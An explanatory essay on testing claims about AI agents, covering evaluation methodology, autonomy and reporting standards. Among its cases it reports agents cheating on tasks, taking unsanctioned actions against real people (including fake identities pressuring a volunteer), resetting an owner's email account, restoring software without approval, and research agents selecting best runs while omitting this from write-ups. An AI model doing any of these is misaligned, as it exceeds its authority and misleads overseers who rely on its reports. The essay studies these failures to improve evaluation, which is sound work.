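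The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found that every model in its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* attempted to cheat in some runs. A model judge flagged the attempts, and AISI calls the resulting rates lower bounds because the judge may miss some. The rates did not rise or fall consistently with the models' ability, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter too.

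Kouremetis also tested the claim that an agent will not cheat if its user forbids it. He ran 22 models on 23 tasks under three prompts: one with no instruction about cheating, one that told the agent to solve the task legitimately, and one that listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. The strictest prompt cut cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some tasks by cheating.

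The prompts seemed to increase cheating in four models. This may be chance, since the total of 1,518 runs implies one run per model, task and prompt, or 23 runs per model under each prompt. One model never cheated in its 23 runs without the instruction, but its true cheating rate in that condition could still be 12%.

### Failures without a rate

Testing whether a failure is possible does not require a representative set of tasks. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues) describes two weeks in February 2026 in which twenty AI researchers tried to make agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5, and each had its own computer, stored memory, an email account and access to a chat server. The researchers identified at least ten significant security breaches and wrote up eleven case studies.

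In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, to keep a secret and later to delete the email containing it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, but when the researcher kept pressing, it offered to reset the whole email account. It asked for confirmation, received it and reset the account, which cut off its own access to the owner's mail setup. Ash had not properly checked that the secret was gone.

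The case refutes a claim that such an agent will protect its owner's property from strangers. It does not show how often the agent would fail, and Shapira and colleagues state that they did not aim to estimate failure rates. The researchers could change their approach until something worked, and the paper presents a selection of the results. Even a failure rate calculated from all their attempts would depend on their skill and persistence.

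The developers of OpenClaw, the harness the agents used, could fairly reply that the setup ignored their security advice against giving strangers direct access to an agent. These cases would refute a claim about agents that deal with the public, but not one restricted to the recommended setup.

Lists of real incidents also can't show how often agents misbehave. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both exceeded its authority and deceived someone, but calculating a rate would also require the number of runs without such a case.

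### Testing when an agent crosses a boundary

An experimenter can learn more by varying the conditions under which an agent might misbehave. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, did this with a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of several changes. They varied three things:

- whether the agent was under pressure, such as an approaching deadline;
- whether the harness replaced the agent's history with a summary that left out the rules on what it must not do;
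- whether a forbidden action was available.

This gave eight conditions. Ying and colleagues ran each of five models five times in each of six scenarios under every condition, for 1,200 runs. The task was always legitimate, and the agent could always finish safely, even if that meant reporting that it was stuck. A program checked the state of the simulated system and counted a failure only if an unauthorised action had taken effect. The table combines the runs with and without pressure.

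| | No forbidden action available | Forbidden action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in view | 0 of 300 | 28 of 300 (9.3%) |
| Rules left out | 0 of 300 | 165 of 300 (55%) |

The two zeros are not evidence of good behaviour, because the agents in those runs had no forbidden action available and could not have failed. The paper nonetheless gives each zero a confidence interval of 0% to 1.26%. The informative comparison is in the right-hand column, where leaving out the rules raised the failure rate by about 46 points. In those runs, pressure raised it from 49.3% to 60.7%, though the effect ranged from a rise of 26.6 points in one model to a fall of 6.7 points in another.

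The 9.3% is an average over six scenarios, but all the failures behind it came from one. In that scenario, the agent had to recover a missing file using only one laboratory's resources, and to report that it was blocked if it couldn't. Agents that could see the rules broke them in 28 of 50 runs of this scenario and in none of the 250 runs of the other five. These figures follow from the totals. Agents broke the rules in 78 of this scenario's 200 runs. The rules were missing and a forbidden action was available in only 50 of the 200, so at least 28 of the failures happened with the rules in view. All six scenarios together had only 28 such failures, so none came from the other five.

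Ying and colleagues then wrote ten new scenarios, each with pressure and a forbidden action the agent could take. Agents failed in 62% of 250 runs without the rules and in none of 250 with them. A developer who had tested all the scenarios except the one with the missing file would have had 500 clean runs with the rules in view, and the formula would have put the failure rate below 0.6%. Counting the 15 scenarios instead of the 500 runs would have given an upper limit of 18%, which is a much fairer summary of what the developer knew.

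One of the new scenarios tests the claim that an agent asks for approval before acting. After a software update fails, the agent must prepare to restore the previous version but wait for a named person to approve the restoration. The agent followed this rule in all 25 runs where it could see the rule, but restored the old version without approval in all 25 runs where the summary left the rule out.

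To test whether the missing rules or the summary itself caused the failures, Ying and colleagues added an arm in which the harness summarised the history but kept the rules. Agents failed in none of 100 runs, compared with 87% when the summary omitted the rules. The comparison used the four scenarios with the highest failure rates, so the 87% overstates the rate in the others, but the difference between the two arms is still clear.

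These results concern the whole agent, including the harness, more than the model's willingness to obey, because an agent that has lost a rule is not knowingly disobeying it. The researchers omitted the rules on purpose, so the experiment shows what happens when a summary loses a rule. Finding out how often summaries lose rules would require examining the ones ordinary harnesses produce.

### Unsanctioned actions on the open internet

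In late July 2026, AISI found that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during a test of hacking ability (*Incident Report*). Willison (2026) quotes the technical report's count of 19 such actions in 122 attempts at two challenges. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that the test involved seven models and that the actions came from ten runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

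In the most serious case, an agent running Mythos 5 created fake identities and pressured a volunteer on a real software project to approve malicious code. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

The 8% rate (10 of 122 runs) is a poor estimate of how often agents do this. AISI had given the agents internet access and disabled the developers' safety filters in order to measure the models' full ability. Some prompts were also misconfigured. Out-Law, a legal news service, reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do online. OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use.

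The test is no more reassuring about the five models that took no such action. If AISI had divided the attempts evenly, each model would have had about 17, and finding no such action in 17 independent runs is consistent with a rate of up to 16%.

Researchers disagree about what the incident means. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American that AISI had asked the agents to hack and they hacked, so talk of agents "going rogue" hides the human decisions behind the incident. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, thinks the problem is serious because agents from several developers have chosen unauthorised routes when these looked useful. In some runs, the agents exceeded their instructions even though they could have completed the task as intended, which supports Hobbhahn's view. A factorial experiment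 could show how much each condition contributed, for example by varying whether the limits on internet use are stated and whether the filters are on.

AISI has since moved this kind of test into simulation, where the agents can't reach real people. Its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra, with its safety filters off, took unsanctioned actions more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. Gray Swan found that a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, had the lowest cheating rate of any model it tested. These findings are compatible because the versions, tasks and safeguards all differed. But neither could have been predicted from the other, and a developer who published only one would give customers an incomplete picture.

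Changing only the model version can greatly change how an agent behaves. In *Toward Agentic Governance* (Zhang, Chu and Krishnan, 2026), models decided whether to respond when someone challenged a forum post. On the same posts, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 differed by 27.9 percentage points in how often they declined. Models differed even when instructed to decline every time. Four did so at least 99.9% of the time, but Claude did so only 93.5% of the time. A clean test result therefore applies only to the version and instructions tested, and a developer who changes either needs new runs.

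### When the agent recognises the test

All of these calculations assume that an agent behaves the same way in a test as in use. That may not hold if the agent recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness.

OpenAI reports that Apollo Research tested whether GPT-5.5 would sandbag, or deliberately do badly. Apollo told the model, in effect, that high scores might lead its developer to remove some of its abilities or block its release. Wrong answers could therefore help it avoid both outcomes. GPT-5.5 scored 100% on two sets of questions and 99.6% on a third, so there was almost no sign of sandbagging.

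Apollo also read the model's written reasoning. In 52% of the samples from the sandbagging condition, it found moderate or stronger signs that the model recognised a test of alignment (whether a model acts as its developers intend). It found no such signs in the comparison samples.

The good scores could mean that GPT-5.5 has no tendency to sandbag, or that it answered honestly because it suspected Apollo was measuring honesty. They are evidence of how the model behaves when it suspects a test, but weaker evidence of how it would behave in a real situation where a high score would have bad consequences for the model.

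More runs of the same kind would not help, because the model would recognise those too. Discarding the runs in which the model wrote that it recognised a test would not solve the problem either. In an experiment with 300 clean runs, discarding 52% would leave 144 and raise the upper limit on the failure rate from 1% to 2%. Even the 2% limit would be too optimistic, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. The remaining runs might also differ from the discarded ones in ways that affect how the model behaves.

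The contrast between 52% and zero suggests that the part of the scenario that created the temptation also revealed that it was a test. An experimenter could write several versions of that part, of varying realism, and assign them at random. If the model behaved equally well in all of them while signs that it recognized the test fell sharply, the reassuring result would be more convincing. If it behaved worse in the realistic versions, the original score would have been misleading.

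Awareness of being tested can also make an agent look worse than it is. A model that believes a scenario is fictional may do things it would not do in a real one. Palisade suspected that some of the models it tested believed this.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

These problems all apply to the broadest such claim, that a developer's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human intentions. Anthropic claimed in a risk report that this risk was low for its models as of July 2026. METR reviewed the claim in October 2026. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

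METR's position is consistent, because a developer can argue that an agent will not do something by showing either that it can't or that it wouldn't. Showing that it wouldn't requires evidence about its behaviour in situations where misbehaving is possible and tempting, which is subject to all the problems of rare events, narrow scenarios and evaluation awareness. To show that it can't, the developer needs only evidence that the agent fails at the harmful task when it tries its best.

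A claim that an agent lacks the ability to misbehave is easier to test, but the agent may fail a test only because the experimenter gave it too little help. OpenAI cites a test by AISI in which raising an agent's budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved its performance on simulated hacking tasks by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the test had not found the limit of what the agent could do. Even a well-supported argument that agents lack the ability covers only the models tested, and Anthropic would have to make it again for each more capable model.

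## Tests of claims that agents work without people

Developers often call an agent "autonomous" when it can do a long job without help, but the word has several meanings. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code. It also reported that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. Both can be true, because an agent can write nearly all the code and still need help with most changes.

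### Four questions about autonomy

An experimenter can test a claim of autonomy by dividing it into four questions, each with its own comparison:

| Question | What to record | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| How often did people step in? | Every human message, repair and extension of time | The same task with nobody allowed to step in |
| Who chose the problem? | The original instruction, and any other problems the agent attempted | Problems the agent picked from a whole field, and problems experts picked for it |
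| Who judged the result? | The judge, and whether the judge knew that an agent had done the work | The agent's own verdict and an independent measurement |
| Would the result have come without the agent? | The time and money that people and agents spent | People doing the same job without the agent |

People can also give guidance before a run begins. The written research procedure in the HydroMind experiment was human guidance, although nobody spoke to the agent while it worked. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports OpenAI's claim that a brief prompt was enough for Sol to find training settings, choose processors and run the script for the later stages of Luna's training. A brief prompt suggests that people gave few instructions, but it doesn't show how much of the script and surrounding software they had already prepared.

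The choice of problem matters because developers can try an agent on many problems and announce only the one it solved. Even developers who choose honestly tend to favour problems that suit the agent. Success on one task is also weak evidence of how the agent would do on the rest of a job. Epoch AI, a research group, divides AI research into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it.

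### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI also tested whether agents could carry out a research project from idea to result (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, had to invent a method of training language models that was as good as one people had recently invented. The human method trains a model on its own previous mistakes, and neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper that introduced it. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, no internet access and a strong existing method to improve on.

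On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method made training much slower, and some of its gain came from outside the scope of the task. Epoch AI corrected for both and reduced the figure to 15%. Even this small improvement seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. When Epoch AI first published the results on 7 October, it estimated that Fable 5 had achieved 2% of the human method's gain.

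Both models reported better results than they had achieved. They repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the trained model). Even if a method is useless and its scores vary at random, the best of ten runs will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean. Fable 5's write-up mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol's did not mention them at all. The browser agents had reported success after failing, but these models misled mostly by omission, so a reader would have had to check the runs to find the problem.

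Further runs helped to distinguish the agents' ability to come up with an idea from their ability to carry it out. The training data for GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 probably included the human method. Astra achieved the highest score by partly rebuilding that method, without disclosing this, while Fable 5.1 tried it and abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of the three matched the original score, so lacking the idea was not the only obstacle.

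The test used only one human invention, and it was a success, as published methods usually are. Many human teams with 3,000 hours of processor time would also fail to find a method as good. The result shows that these models did not match one successful human project. To learn how they compare with human researchers in general, Epoch AI would need to give several human teams the same starting method and resources.

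### Two unpublished research questions

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, asked agents for complete research papers instead of a score. They gave an agent the central question from each of two papers that were not yet public, and an author of the original paper graded the result as a conference reviewer would. One question concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments.

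The agents did nearly all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two finished papers. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected them to get stuck on errors. But the graders rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas were reasonable and resembled the original researchers' first approaches, but the agents gave up on them after small, weak tests. The one studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 budget. Each could ask a fresh copy of the model to review its draft. These reviews never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of trying a new approach.

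Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. This makes them look more honest than the models in Epoch AI's test, but those models had a different goal. They had to raise a number, which they could do by repeating runs.

People stepped in three times. They fixed a fault in the harness, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked for clearer writing. The agents carried out the experiments without help, but "without human help" would not describe the whole project.

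Two rejections are weak evidence about how often such agents would succeed. Two failures in two independent attempts are compatible with a success rate of up to 78%, by the formula for a clean record. Leading AI conferences accept roughly a quarter of submissions, so two typical human papers would both be rejected more than half the time. The very low scores and the graders' detailed criticisms are more informative than the rejections.

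The graders also knew that an agent had written the papers, and they had spent months on their own answers. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. As a check, they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in a different harness and saw most of the same failures, although this agent found more realistic data. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because Anthropic had restricted the model's abilities in frontier AI research. Those restrictions may also have held it back in Epoch AI's test.

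A fairer comparison would mix the agents' papers with papers that people wrote in six days on the same questions, without telling the graders which were which. Ordinary blind review would be a poor substitute. When the conference NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. A developer could also submit many papers and mention only the one that was accepted.

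Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports a broader test from November, with 25 machine-learning research challenges. The agents had 12 hours and had to design their own experiments and measures of success. All five models fell below the target.

### Claimed and real improvements

An agent that works alone has to judge its own experiments, because each verdict affects what it tries next. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' verdicts with logged results on two tasks, training a small language model faster than the standing record and improving computer chip designs. The table shows how often an experiment really beat the best result so far in its run.

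| What the agent concluded | Training speed (310 experiments) | Chip design (150 experiments) |
|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% |
| No stated verdict | 3% | 31% |

On the training task, results that agents called improvements were far more likely to be real gains than results they dismissed. On the chip task, experiments that agents called improvements beat the previous best no more often than those they said nothing about. The errors also affected later work on the training task, where 194 of 324 follow-up experiments (60%) built on a gain that was not real.

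An agent's claim of improvement counted as false if any earlier attempt had done better, even if the agent was right that the change had improved on its last attempt. Random variation can also make a logged result look like a record. On the training task, repeating the same settings changed the result by more than most changes of settings did. The 16% and 29% are therefore rough, and they come from two of the three benchmarks that Shi and colleagues studied, not from all 119 runs.

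The study also suggests that hours of unattended work are a poor measure of autonomy. The median chip-design run stopped after 19% of its allotted time, much as the agents in the Kirgis study left most of their money unspent. Across 85 runs, the number of steps had almost no relation to the final ranking. Better runs tended to test more new ideas in their second half, but this correlation doesn't show that testing new ideas improves results, because an agent that is better at research might also have more ideas. An experimenter could check by telling a random half of the agents, midway through, to test something new, and then comparing the two groups.

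### What agents have achieved in mathematics

AI can do more in research than these failures suggest. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that an unreleased version of Claude had made a large advance on a question related to the Riemann hypothesis, which says that certain points of a function all lie on one line. According to *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), mathematicians had previously proved this for about 42% of the points. Claude raised the figure to more than 66%, which was still a partial result. A proof of the full hypothesis, produced with AI, followed in November.

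In September, about ten thousand OpenAI agents took 88 hours to prove that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when a smooth outside force drives the fluid. Checking the proof by computer took another 17 hours.

The Riemann result from August shows how the four questions apply to a success. An Anthropic employee with no mathematical training chose the problem and left every mathematical decision to the model, which generated more than 600 initial ideas and coordinated about sixty other agents. People contributed mostly after the model had found the argument, by condensing it and looking for gaps. The program Lean checked every step of the final proof.

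Lean, a proof checker, also helps explain why agents can do so well in mathematics while misjudging their own machine-learning experiments. It rejects every faulty step in a proof, whereas noise in a training run can make a useless method look good.

The Navier–Stokes result shows why the fourth question is hard. The day before OpenAI's announcement, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge posted proofs of similar breakdowns in two related systems of equations, after about a year of work with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster says OpenAI began its run after hearing of their progress. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from his Codex prompts. The pair might have reached the same result without OpenAI's ten thousand agents, but they were using AI too, so their work does not show when mathematicians would have reached it without AI.

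Gusev and Bernal Neira also gave groups of agents more freedom, providing a scope (sometimes a whole field) and access to papers and computing tools, but no scientific ideas. Within weeks, the agents had produced more notes, drafts and proofs than the two researchers could review in months. The researchers found no major scientific error in the part they had checked, but they do not yet know how much of the rest is correct or new. They argue that a failure is evidence about one model on one date, while later models usually keep abilities that earlier ones have shown. The tests by Epoch AI and by Kirgis and colleagues should be read that way and repeated with each new generation of models.

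### How much people guided an enzyme search

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system that biologists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what the new system did.

CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, but thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times in September that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

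At least three explanations are possible. The agents may have found the system independently, people may have steered them towards it, or information from the Copenhagen work may have reached them. A complete log of human guidance would help to settle whether people steered them. It would need to include the original instruction, the reason for choosing those databases, every later message, and the candidates that people discarded or asked the agents to pursue. Without such a log, outsiders cannot tell whether the agents led the search or depended on a biologist's hint.

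Anthropic could also rerun the search, since it took less than a day. It could give some agents only the original instruction and others the later human messages as well, and repeat each search several times. If the agents given the messages found the enzyme system often and the others rarely did, the guidance mattered. To test for a leak through training, Anthropic could repeat the unguided search with a model it had finished training before the Copenhagen team shared its work. A success would show that the agents did not need the leak, but a failure would be harder to interpret, because an older model may be less capable.

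### Time saved by programmers

A developer may claim only that an agent saves people time. The best-known controlled test of that claim is still METR's trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and they took 19% longer with AI. They had expected AI to make them 24% faster, and afterwards they believed it had made them 20% faster.

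That result is now out of date because it describes the tools of early 2025. When METR repeated the trial later that year, programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Both confidence intervals included zero, but programmers withheld some tasks from the trial, which probably made the savings look too small.

The gap between the programmers' beliefs and their measured times still matters, because companies often estimate time saved by asking their staff. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that a staff survey about the company's models provided little evidence about risk, partly because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* raises similar doubts about a survey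 in which Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold productivity gain, including doubts about what they were asked and how long they spent answering.

Counting output avoids relying on people's beliefs, but the quality of the output may change. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents must have more than doubled researchers' output. His calculation assumes that each line is as good and as concise as before, and others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

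### Whether AI is speeding up whole laboratories

In November 2026, METR estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before. METR's staff had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and had interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on an index of several benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding 19 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4.

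In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Outsiders cannot fully check this guess because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

By contrast, Google DeepMind reported in October that it had found no significant speed-up in its own progress and that its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, according to Decrypt. The company attributed an above-trend score for Gemini 4 Argon to more computing power and organisational investment. But The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief in the headline, said in a late-November interview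 that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

The two companies may differ, but their reports don't show that AI caused the difference. Each report compares a company with its own past, without a comparison group of researchers who worked without AI over the same period. Staff, methods and computing power changed along with the AI tools. The companies also use different indexes, so an acceleration on one might not appear on the other. And because the finding of "no significant speed-up" has no margin of error, there might still have been a modest speed-up.

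Computing power shows how much the missing comparison matters. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in the computing used to train models did not explain the acceleration. But researchers also need computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

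progress is proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45

where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is the computing power available for experiments. Doubling labour alone would multiply progress by 1.46, while doubling both would multiply it by 2. Tadepalli argues that Anthropic had good reason to expand its experiments as AI made its researchers more productive, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half.

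Part of this disagreement is about what counts as an effect of AI. If Anthropic bought more computing power because AI had made its researchers faster, then AI indirectly caused the progress that came from that computing power. Someone deciding whether to restrict computing power would want to separate this progress from the progress AI caused directly, while someone predicting how fast AI will improve might want to combine them.

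A laboratory could measure the direct effect with an experiment. It would first list its planned projects, so that nobody could hold back the ones most suited to AI, and then randomly assign each to a team with the newest model or a team with a year-old model. All teams would have equal computing power, and the laboratory would measure how long each project took to reach a result fixed in advance. The teams would also need separate code, because otherwise teams with the older model could benefit from tools built by the newest model.

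## What a report on an agent's behaviour should contain

Outsiders can't fully check the reports on whether AI is speeding up research at Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and they usually can't check smaller claims either. *From Claim to Check* (Chaudhury) took 61 claims from 16 documents by 12 model creators and tried to validate each using only the information released with it. Only 21% could be directly verified. The main obstacles were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the tests, and no access to the underlying material.

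Chaudhury calls the audit a proof of concept. Even if the 61 claims were a random sample, the true share could be between about 13% and 33%. In *From Claims to Compliance*, Mahule rated 412 claims on a different scale. The claims came from 68 model cards (documents that developers publish with a model) and 24 benchmark reports, and 38.1% were well supported. Safety claims had the weakest support, with 26.3% well supported and 28.1% unsubstantiated. The two scales are not comparable, but most claims fell short on both.

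Those audits mainly covered models. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) searched public documents on 30 leading agents, as of 31 December 2025. They looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing in 135 of 240 cases. Only four agents had safety documents about the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Elsewhere in the paper, they count only two with a dedicated document. For 25 of the 30 agents, the developer disclosed no results from its own safety tests. Developers may have run tests without publishing the results, and some may have published more since, but customers couldn't read those results at the time.

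A safety report on the underlying model is a poor substitute for a report on the agent. In the experiment by Ying and colleagues, agents broke rules mostly when the harness had left those rules out of a summary. Testing the model without that harness would have missed the problem.

Developers who publish a score rarely say what happened to the runs that crashed. Masters and colleagues examined 50 popular code repositories for training and evaluating models, and none reported the number of failed or skipped runs beside the headline score. Most dropped these runs without showing a count, and others included them in the score without saying so.

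A report should state whether missing answers were counted as failures or left out. Either rule is defensible, but the choice can change the results. Two agents built on the same version of GPT-4o attempted the same 500 programming tasks. One submitted nothing on 50 tasks and the other on four. The gap between their success rates was 15.6 percentage points if missing answers counted as failures and 13.3 if they were left out.

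Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) wrote *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* after finding two reports whose scores differed by about ten points for what was nominally the same model on the same benchmark. An afternoon of reading did not explain the difference. They scored well-known papers from 0 to 1 on how fully they described their runs. Eight papers on agent benchmarks averaged 0.38, compared with 0.66 for four on older benchmarks with fixed questions. None of the eight included the cost of running the models. One person did all the scoring, so the averages are approximate.

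### Four proposed remedies

Masters and colleagues propose that researchers publish a "rollout card" with each score. The card contains the record of each run (or "rollout"), including failures, and the rule used to calculate the score from those records. It also lists what the calculation left out. Anyone can then apply a different rule to the same runs.

In MLE-Bench, agents enter past data-science competitions. The same submissions scored 34.2% if success meant beating the median competitor and 13.3% if it meant winning a gold medal. This 20.9-point difference was the largest in the study. On two benchmarks where a model gives a single answer, changing the definition of success moved scores by 1 point or less.

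A rollout card would have helped with several of the errors in earlier sections. Chen could correct his inflated success rates only because he had kept every tool call. With a card, a reader could have found and corrected the error too. But readers can't see runs that the developer left out of the card. Masters and colleagues acknowledge that cards do not prevent selective reporting, so preregistration is still useful.

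OpenAI's May 2026 guidance for outside evaluators asks them to report the claim, the tasks, the model and harness, the budget, and their checks for problems such as cheating, leaked answers and broken tasks. The right harness depends on the claim. Evaluators should use the strongest realistic setup to find out what a model can do, and a shared setup to compare models.

The guidance also suggests reporting the expected cost of each success. An agent that succeeds once in 20 attempts at $2 each costs $40 per success, which may be good value if a program can pick out the correct answer. A larger budget closed the gap between two harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.1, so reporting budgets would have explained that gap.

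In a footnote, OpenAI leaves open how outsiders should test claims about misalignment or a model's tendencies. It notes that a harness that lets an agent work longer may also change how the agent misbehaves. This is a large omission because these claims include promises that an agent won't cheat or delete files. The advice on capability does not carry over to them. A stronger harness gives a better estimate of what a model can do, but a customer who wants to know how often an agent misbehaves needs it tested in the harness they will use.

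STREAM is a checklist for reports on whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its items include the number of test questions, the grading method, the margin of error, the scores of human experts and the result that would have refuted the conclusion. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied it to reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports predate the checklist and were among the most detailed of spring 2025. None specified a result that would have refuted its conclusions or fully described how the testers drew out the model's abilities.

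One of STREAM's examples shows why such details matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and an earlier model, o1, both scored 59% on a virology test, which suggested no progress. It had used a version in which each question has a single correct choice. On the harder version that the test's makers later recommended, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. STREAM asks developers to point out such departures from the standard method.

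The fourth proposal, from Solozobov's *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026), is to score surviving records on whether they are enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim is about. The records should show what the agent did, what it had permission to do, which rules applied and what any monitoring system could see. Four sets of existing records that looked alike scored from 0.458 to 0.833 out of 1. None contained enough information to replay a decision under changed conditions.

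This evidence is preliminary, because Solozobov ran no new tests and nobody has shown that safety claims with higher scores are more often true. But the question is a good one. In Ying and colleagues' experiment, agents restored old software without approval. A log of their actions would have shown the restoration, but not whether the agents could still see the rule requiring approval. The developer needs a model that follows rules more reliably if they could see the rule, and a better summary if they could not.

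All four proposals treat a score alone as too little evidence and require some record of how the evaluator obtained it. The table compares the three that specify what to publish.

| Item | Rollout cards | OpenAI's guidance | STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim that the test addresses | No | Yes | Yes |
| Tasks and setup | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scoring method | Yes | For comparisons | Yes |
| Runs left out of the score | Yes | Partly | No |
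| Margin of error | No | No | Yes |
| Result that would refute the conclusion | No | No | Yes |
| Record of every run | Yes | No | No |

### A short reporting form

The form below combines these items and adds a manipulation check, which neither OpenAI's guidance nor STREAM includes. It ends with a wording of the claim that the result supports. In this invented example, a company sells a customer-service agent with a component called Refund Guard, which makes the agent reread the shop's refund policy before each payment.

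| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim as published | "Refund Guard stops our agent from paying refunds that your policy forbids" (product page, 2 March) |
| Claim tested | With Refund Guard, the agent pays fewer forbidden refunds |
| Result that would refute it | As published: any forbidden refund with Refund Guard on. As tested: a 95% confidence interval that rules out a reduction of 5 percentage points or more |
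| System | Model version 4.1, harness version 2.3, default settings; all runs on 9–11 March |
| Comparison | The same agent with a placebo: it rereads a style guide of equal length |
| Tasks | 400 requests for forbidden refunds, drawn at random from last year's, one per customer; each run once per arm, in random order |
| Outcome | A program checks the payment records; the company fixed the rule before the first run |
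| Budget | At most 30 steps and 200,000 tokens per run in both arms |
| Side effects | On 200 further requests where a refund was due, the agent paid 186 with Refund Guard and 189 with the placebo |
| Runs | 1,200 started and 18 discarded: the test server failed on nine of the 400 main requests, so both runs of each were dropped. Another 60 pilot runs are not counted |
| Result | Forbidden refunds on 43 of 391 requests (11.0%) with Refund Guard and 74 of 391 (18.9%) with the placebo. Reduction: 7.9 points (95% interval 3.7 to 12.1) |
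| Worst case for the discarded runs | Reduction: 5.5 points (1.1 to 9.9) |
| Checks | The logs show the policy step in every Refund Guard run and no placebo run. The scoring program was right on 40 runs with known answers |
| Records | All runs and the scoring program are public, with customers' names removed |
| Who tested it | The seller, with no outside review |
| Wording supported | "In our test, Refund Guard cut forbidden refunds from about 19% of such requests to 11%" |

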